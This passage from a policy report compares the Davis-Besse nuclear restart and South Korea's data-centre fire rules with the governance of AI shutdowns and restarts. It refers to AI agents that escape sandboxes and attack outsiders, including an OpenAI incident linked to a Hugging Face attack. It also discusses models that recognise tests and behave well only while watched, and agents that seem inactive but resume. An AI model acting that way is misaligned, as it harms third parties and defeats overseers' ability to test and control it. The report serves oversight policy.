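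The search for other damage also uncovered faults unrelated to the nozzles. Debris could have damaged the pumps that inject water into the reactor in an emergency, and the plant might have needed those pumps if the lining had burst. A narrower investigation, confined to the hole, could have missed this. OpenAI's repair of its package server on 5 July was narrow in the same way.

The panel and FirstEnergy discussed progress at monthly public meetings. The NRC published transcripts or summaries, and the panel held other meetings to hear from residents. As the work neared its end, the panel asked NRC staff whether they had any concerns about a restart. It listed each concern and recorded how it was resolved, according to *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004). John Grobe, who chaired the panel, recommended approval on 26 February, but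 the regional administrator, James Caldwell, made the decision and signed it on 8 March.

The NRC kept supervising the plant after approving its restart. Inspectors watched around the clock as the plant started up, and the panel stayed in place with an extra inspector on site. The NRC also ordered annual independent reviews of the plant's operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture for five years, and an extra inspection of the reactor's cooling system partway through its next run.

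### What the shutdown cost

Davis-Besse was closed for 751 days. Repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, or roughly $800,000 a day. The company also paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and, in 2006, $28 million to settle a criminal case over the misleading information. Judging by these costs, it would have saved a great deal by closing the plant and inspecting the head a few years earlier.

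An AI company could not tolerate a shutdown as long as the 751 days at Davis-Besse. At two dollars per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, six times the daily cost at Davis-Besse, or $3.6 billion over the same period. But the chips could run other software during an investigation, unlike a nuclear plant, which can do nothing useful without its reactor.

The results of the shutdown were mixed. In 2010 workers found cracks in the nozzles of the replacement head, which had been in use for only about six years. They found the cracks before the acid had done serious damage, so the plant's inspections had evidently improved a great deal. FirstEnergy installed another new head in 2011, with nozzles made of a more resistant alloy.

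It is hard to tell how much the panel contributed to the improvement, since the company already had a strong reason to improve after such an expensive mistake. The NRC thought well enough of the procedure to use it again at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which was shut from April 2011 to December 2013. Both cases suggest that a thorough review of a troubled organisation takes at least a couple of years.

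### The argument over nuclear rules for AI

Several prominent figures have proposed nuclear regulation as a model for AI, but they mean different things by it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Those powers are closer to the NRC's. The IAEA mainly checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, and it cannot order a power plant to close.

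*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) borrowed more directly from the regulation of power plants and other hazardous industries. It proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that its risks are below an acceptable level before they go ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas the NRC's inspector general thought the agency had wrongly taken on that burden itself at Davis-Besse.

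Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, took the opposite view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They pointed out that governments know what nuclear material is and can trace it, whereas people can't agree on what counts as AI. Tracing matters in an emergency. When FirstEnergy stopped its reactor, the hazard stayed in one building in Ohio, but a model can have copies in ten countries, and an inspector at one data centre may not know the others exist.

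Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model does harm depends largely on who is using it and for what, so testing a model by itself cannot establish that it is safe. If they are right, no restart test could clear a model the way a leak test clears a reactor head. Their argument is strongest for misuse. It is weaker for an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and attacks a stranger, because the agent has misbehaved regardless of what its user wanted.

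But testing for that is harder than testing a reactor head for leaks, because some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Nuclear engineers also know the main ways a reactor can fail and can measure how close it is to most of them. No agreed test shows that a developer has removed the cause of an agent's behaviour, so the final decision to restart an agent is much riskier.

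Other critics think the nuclear model was too cautious. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blamed excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He has a point about the cost and delay of building US reactors, but hotlines, exercises and 15-minute deadlines were a small part of that cost. A government could require them of AI companies without making anybody wait years for a licence.

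Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding what a company may do. They recommended using limits on risk to help set limits on capabilities, which are easier to test, and basing most decisions on the capability limits. This seems right for now, and it means that AI restart decisions will depend on judgement for some time.

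### Restarting without a safety limit

The NRC relied on judgement at Davis-Besse too. At least 12 of the 31 items on its checklist concerned programmes, management or staff, which no instrument could measure. Inspectors interviewed people, watched them work and decided whether they had "reasonable assurance". Much of that procedure would be usable for AI even without an agreed safety limit.

Restart approval starts with a named official who makes the decision and does not work for the company. Under the NRC's 2023 manual, the regional administrator makes the decision, and senior officials at headquarters must review and agree to it. OpenAI, by contrast, was still deciding in late August who inside the company should do this. An outside official might know less about the model than the developer's engineers, but would have no launch date to meet.

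The official needs a written checklist, public as far as security allows. Writing it commits the regulator to its conditions before the company starts pressing for permission. The panel at Davis-Besse took three and a half months to issue the first version of its checklist. That would be far too slow for AI, so a regulator should have a standard list ready, including checks like those that OpenAI's experience suggested. The regulator should be free to add items, as the panel did, and should record the evidence that settled each one.

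A regulator could, with little effort, privately ask its own inspectors and the developer's engineers for their concerns, and require a written answer to each one. The engineers may know that a fix is superficial long before an outsider could find out.

The restart should happen in stages, each with conditions for stopping. For example, the chips might go back to unrelated work first. The suspect model could then run for a week with no outside connections, followed by a month with a few hundred users, while inspectors watched its activity around the clock. If it tried to get round a restriction, the process would return to the first stage. Staging is more valuable for AI than for a reactor because it partly makes up for the lack of a reliable test beforehand. It would not catch a model that behaved well only while it was closely watched.

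Inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as two do at each operating nuclear plant. Posting two at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take only 12 people, although it may be hard to find 12 who understand frontier AI and will accept a government salary. They should sit in the developers' offices, where people can see what a model is doing, rather than in the data centres. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors throughout and they still missed the hole in the reactor head, so inspectors at AI companies would need the authority to demand records and the time to read them.

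AI models become obsolete quickly, so after a long shutdown a developer might prefer to abandon the suspect model and train a new one. The checklist should also apply to the new model, at least where it shares the old one's data or training methods. The replacement head at Davis-Besse was unused and passed its tests, but its nozzles were made of the same alloy as the ones that had cracked.

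## South Korea's data-centre rules after two fires

A battery fire at a South Korean data centre in October 2022 disrupted the country's most popular messaging service for more than five days. The government then required disaster plans, inspections and reporting from large private data centres. A second battery fire, in September 2025, stopped 709 systems at the government's own data centre in Daejeon, and full recovery took 95 days. South Korea's rules aim to keep computers running, so they are a better guide to restarting an AI data centre than to stopping one.

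### The Pangyo fire

The first fire began on 15 October 2022 in the basement battery room of a data centre in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. SK C&C ran the centre for tenants including Kakao, which owns a messaging service, and Naver, a search and shopping company. Their services lost power at about 3:22 p.m., three minutes after the fire started, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident at Pangyo Data Center"*.

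Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT*, reported that government investigators found SK C&C's monitoring system had missed the fire and its gas extinguishers had worked poorly on lithium-ion batteries. Heat probably disabled some of the backup power units, which SK C&C had not fully separated from the batteries. Responders also cut the power so that spraying water would not cause electrical leaks. The fire was out by 11:45 p.m., but power did not return until about 5 a.m. on 19 October.

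Naver kept copies of its services in other data centres and restored most of them within 12 hours. Kakao took 127 hours and 33 minutes. It had a backup system elsewhere, but staff could authorise the switch to it only through servers in Pangyo, according to Daum's *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*. After its own investigation, Kakao also blamed the lack of a team in overall charge of the crisis (Lee, 2022). A developer could make the same mistake with an emergency stop if the software that authorises it runs in the building that has failed.

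Kang (2022) reported that the outage interrupted services from banking to online deliveries and that Kakao's co-chief executive, Whon Namkoong, resigned. The public filed 105,116 reports of damage.

### What the government told the companies to fix

On 6 December the government gave SK C&C, Kakao and Naver a month to report how they would correct their faults. SK C&C had a fire manual but no detailed response plan, and it had not held realistic drills. The government told the company to write scenarios, train staff and report the results. Kakao had to duplicate its management tools at another site, and Naver had to rehearse the complete loss of its main data centre.

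The government also wanted SK C&C to be able to cut power to one zone of the building without sending anyone into it. The same equipment would let an operator shut down only part of a data centre in an AI emergency.

Cha described most of these demands as requests, but Daum reported that the ministry had ordered some of them. South Korea's telecoms disaster rules did not yet cover data centres or online services, so public anger probably mattered more than legal force.

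None of the demands was a condition for restarting. Kakao had resumed normal service almost seven weeks earlier, and investigators still had not established the cause of the fire. Restarting without knowing the cause was reasonable because the messaging service had not started the fire and could not start another. But if a misbehaving AI agent caused an emergency, restarting the service could bring back the cause.

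### Who the rules cover

A bill to regulate data centres stalled in 2020, partly because the internet industry complained of "double regulation", according to Cha's *Kakao Outage... 'Data Center Act' Revisited*. The National Assembly passed amendments to three laws two days after the government published its findings on Pangyo, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *National Assembly passes bill requiring data backup plan of IT service providers* (2022). The amendments took effect in July 2023. Asia Economy's *Approval of the Amendment to the Enforcement Decree* gives the thresholds.

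| | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Computer rooms of 22,500 square metres or incoming power capacity of 40 megawatts, and annual sales of 10 billion won (about $7 million) | Disaster-management plan, named disaster manager, failure reports |
| Large online services | A daily average of 10 million users in South Korea, or 2 per cent of the country's internet traffic | The same |
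| Other data centres | Computer rooms of 500 square metres | Protective measures, insurance, outage reports |

In July 2023 the Ministry of Science and ICT named seven online services, including Kakao, Google and Netflix, and eight data-centre companies as subject to disaster-management obligations, according to Asia Economy's *Nakao, Samsung Electronics, and Google Also Subject to Disaster Management Obligations* (2023). They had to appoint dedicated disaster staff and set criteria for issuing alerts. W.Media's *Data centers in Korea Subject To New Disaster Management* (2023) also lists training and recovery among the duties.

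At roughly 800 H100 chips per megawatt, 40 megawatts would power at most 32,000 chips, so a frontier training cluster would easily pass the size test. But a company that runs a data centre just for its own services has to take the protective measures only if it also passes tests of sales and user numbers. A developer that trained models in South Korea but had few customers there might not have to take those measures.

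The *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection*, known as the Network Act, sets out the duties in the table's last row. As the Act stood in 2024, an operator had to report an outage "without delay" if it lasted longer than a period set by decree. The report had to cover the causes, the emergency measures and the recovery plan. The minister could inspect sites regularly and order corrections.

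Tenants must also cooperate with the operator's protective measures, and a tenant that controls its own rented area must report when a disaster interrupts its service. NC12, by contrast, puts every duty on the operator.

A company that violates the Network Act may have to announce publicly that the government has ordered it to correct the violation. The law on disaster plans also provides for surcharges and administrative fines (Korea Legislation Research Institute translation, 2024).

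### Inspections and drills

The ministry checks data centres against 164 items, such as battery safety and power supply, and online services against 48. Data centres failed 35 items in 2024 and 8 in 2025, DigitalToday reported. In 2024 the ministry issued five corrective orders and 15 recommendations. Sites that cannot physically separate their batteries may propose another safeguard, which outside experts review.

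The decline suggests that inspections have led companies to fix their equipment. It is weaker evidence that staff would cope in an emergency, because the figures include no recovery times from drills.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, built a backup data centre after an earthquake and a typhoon, and aims to recover within four hours. To test this, it cuts the power to its headquarters without warning. A company official said that such drills interrupt service and therefore depend on the chief executive's support, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a South Korean government report on the Daejeon fire. A legal duty to hold the drills would make them less dependent on the chief executive.

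### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for the South Korean government. On 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon site were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement so that a battery fire could not spread to the servers. At about 8:15 p.m. one of the batteries sparked and set the room on fire.

The fire destroyed 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). NIRS cut power to the burning room at 11:02 p.m. and shut down all the site's systems between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning. The full shutdown took three and a half hours and ended ten hours after the fire started. Staff who had practised it could probably do it faster, but these times give governments reason to doubt that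 they could close a large data centre in minutes.

Asia Economy's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that only 28 of the 647 systems then thought to be at the site had backup servers ready to take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no copy outside the building.

Officials worked with a figure of 647 stopped systems until 9 October, when they restored the site's internal management system and found that the true number was 709, according to Asia Economy's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. An AI data centre should keep its list of tenants, jobs and model copies somewhere that will survive a shutdown, because responders could otherwise restart a rogue agent unknowingly.

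### Why private rules did not protect the state

After the Pangyo fire, the government tightened battery safety rules for private data centres, but public ones followed a separate standard. In June 2025, 69.5 per cent of the public facilities running the two most important grades of system still had no separate battery room. The interior ministry did not raise the public standard to at least the private level until February 2026.

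The Daejeon data centre was safer when it opened in 2005, because it had a basement battery room. NIRS put batteries in the server rooms after introducing a government cloud in 2012. It began moving them back to the basement in 2024, in response to the Pangyo fire, and that work caused the Daejeon fire before it was finished.

Responsibility was also unclear. NIRS ran the machines and each ministry ran its own software, but nobody managed the overall risk. In March 2024, one government body asked for a backup for its most important system. NIRS refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that five people faced allegations of professional negligence, but the strategy committee found failings that went far beyond those of the workers in the room.

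AI rules should therefore cover government data centres and laboratories as well as private ones. Government bodies can have incidents too, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its own test agents in 2026.

### What to restart first

NIRS restored cooling first, then network and security equipment, then the government's systems. By 7 a.m. on 28 September, 763 of its 767 core security devices were running, according to Asia Economy's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. An AI data centre should follow the same order, so that monitoring is working before any model starts.

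Officials gave priority to restoring systems that affected public safety, property and the economy. NIRS already graded its systems by importance, from 1 (the most important) to 4. According to Asia Economy's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*, it had restored 77.5 per cent of grade 1 systems and 54.4 per cent of grade 2 systems by 15 October. Some grade 4 systems were also back by then, probably because restarting an undamaged machine was easier than rebuilding a more important one.

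The government published its progress throughout.

| Date | Systems restored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 47 of 647 | 7.3% |
| 9 October | 193 of 709 | 27.2% |
| 15 October | 309 of 709 | 43.6% |
| 23 October | 450 of 709 | 63.5% |
| 14 November | 693 of 709 | 97.7% |
| 30 December | 709 of 709 | 100% |

The public could use these figures to check the government's recovery estimates, which were too optimistic. Officials first estimated that full recovery would take at least two weeks (Asia Economy, *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%*). They soon extended this to as much as a month for the 96 destroyed systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The cabinet eventually approved 178.2 billion won (about $125 million) in emergency funds for the recovery.

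Reporting recovery as a single percentage can also encourage officials to restart whichever services are easiest. In an AI emergency, a regulator should publish the number of safety checks completed as well as the number of services restored.

The strategy committee has since proposed new grades with time limits for recovery. The most important systems would have to recover within an hour, essential public services within 3 to 12 hours, and important administrative systems within five days. Public bodies with recovery systems would also have to hold a live drill at least once a year.

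These grades measure only the harm a system causes by staying off. Anyone deciding whether to restart an AI system also has to consider the harm it might cause once it is running again. A model that hospitals depend on could be the first to restart when ranked by the harm of its outage, but the last when ranked by the risk of running it.

By mid-November, 693 systems were running again in the Daejeon building, but NIRS did not finish moving the batteries until January. The government was under strong pressure to resume and had little choice, because so many public services depended on these systems. The same pressure would not justify restarting a suspect AI model early.

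### Using these rules to stop an AI system

South Korea's rules would protect a fully compliant operator well against a fire, but they could also make a dangerous AI system in its building harder to stop. They encourage online services to spread across several sites, and in its guidelines for 2024 the ministry told data centres to keep running even if the national electricity company cut their supply.

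Article 46-2 of the Network Act gives data-centre operators something close to a shutdown power. An operator may suspend its service, in line with its contract terms, if a fault in one tenant's system is likely to cause serious trouble for the data centre or other tenants' networks. It may also do so if a serious computer security incident occurs and the science minister or the Korea Internet and Security Agency asks it to. The operator must immediately tell its tenants why it is suspending service and for how long.

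This would help an operator that wanted to stop an agent but feared breaking a contract. But the article says the operator "may" suspend service, so the operator could apparently refuse the government's request. An agent that attacked only outsiders would be covered only if officials treated the attack as a serious security incident.

The restart rule is a poor fit for AI. The operator must resume service "immediately" once the event that caused the suspension has ended. No regulator has to approve the restart, whereas the NRC had to approve the restart of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and nobody has to show that the problem won't return. That makes sense for a flood of malicious traffic, but an AI agent that seems to have stopped might only be inactive and could cause trouble again.

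The National Assembly amended the Act again in March 2026, after a series of large hacks. According to BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026), critics had complained that officials could not start investigating until the affected company reported an incident. OpenAI's experience supports the complaint, since a company cannot report an attack by its own agents before noticing it.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

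South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts duties on AI companies rather than data centres. Its safety rules apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The threshold is about the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* explains that companies must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents.

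A model's size alone may not bring it under these rules. The US International Trade Administration lists other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government deliberately applied the law to as few companies as possible.

A draft notice under the Act set a seven-day deadline for reporting a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. If that deadline had applied to OpenAI, a report would have been due on 27 July, counting from the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. That is later than under New York's law but eight days earlier than under California's.

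Enforcement of the AI Basic Act is weak. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the government planned a period of guidance before imposing any fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), less than the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for seven minutes. The minister can order a company to stop breaking the Act, but a developer could lose control of an agent without breaking the Act.

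The government will soon have another opportunity to require shutdown equipment. In May 2026 the National Assembly passed a law to speed up the construction of AI data centres, and it should take effect in February 2027. A decree will set the equipment and size a site needs to qualify, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, *인공지능 데이터센터 산업 진흥에 관한 특별법 국회 본회의 통과* (2026). The decree could require every qualifying site to be able to isolate a single tenant, and to prove it in a live test before opening.
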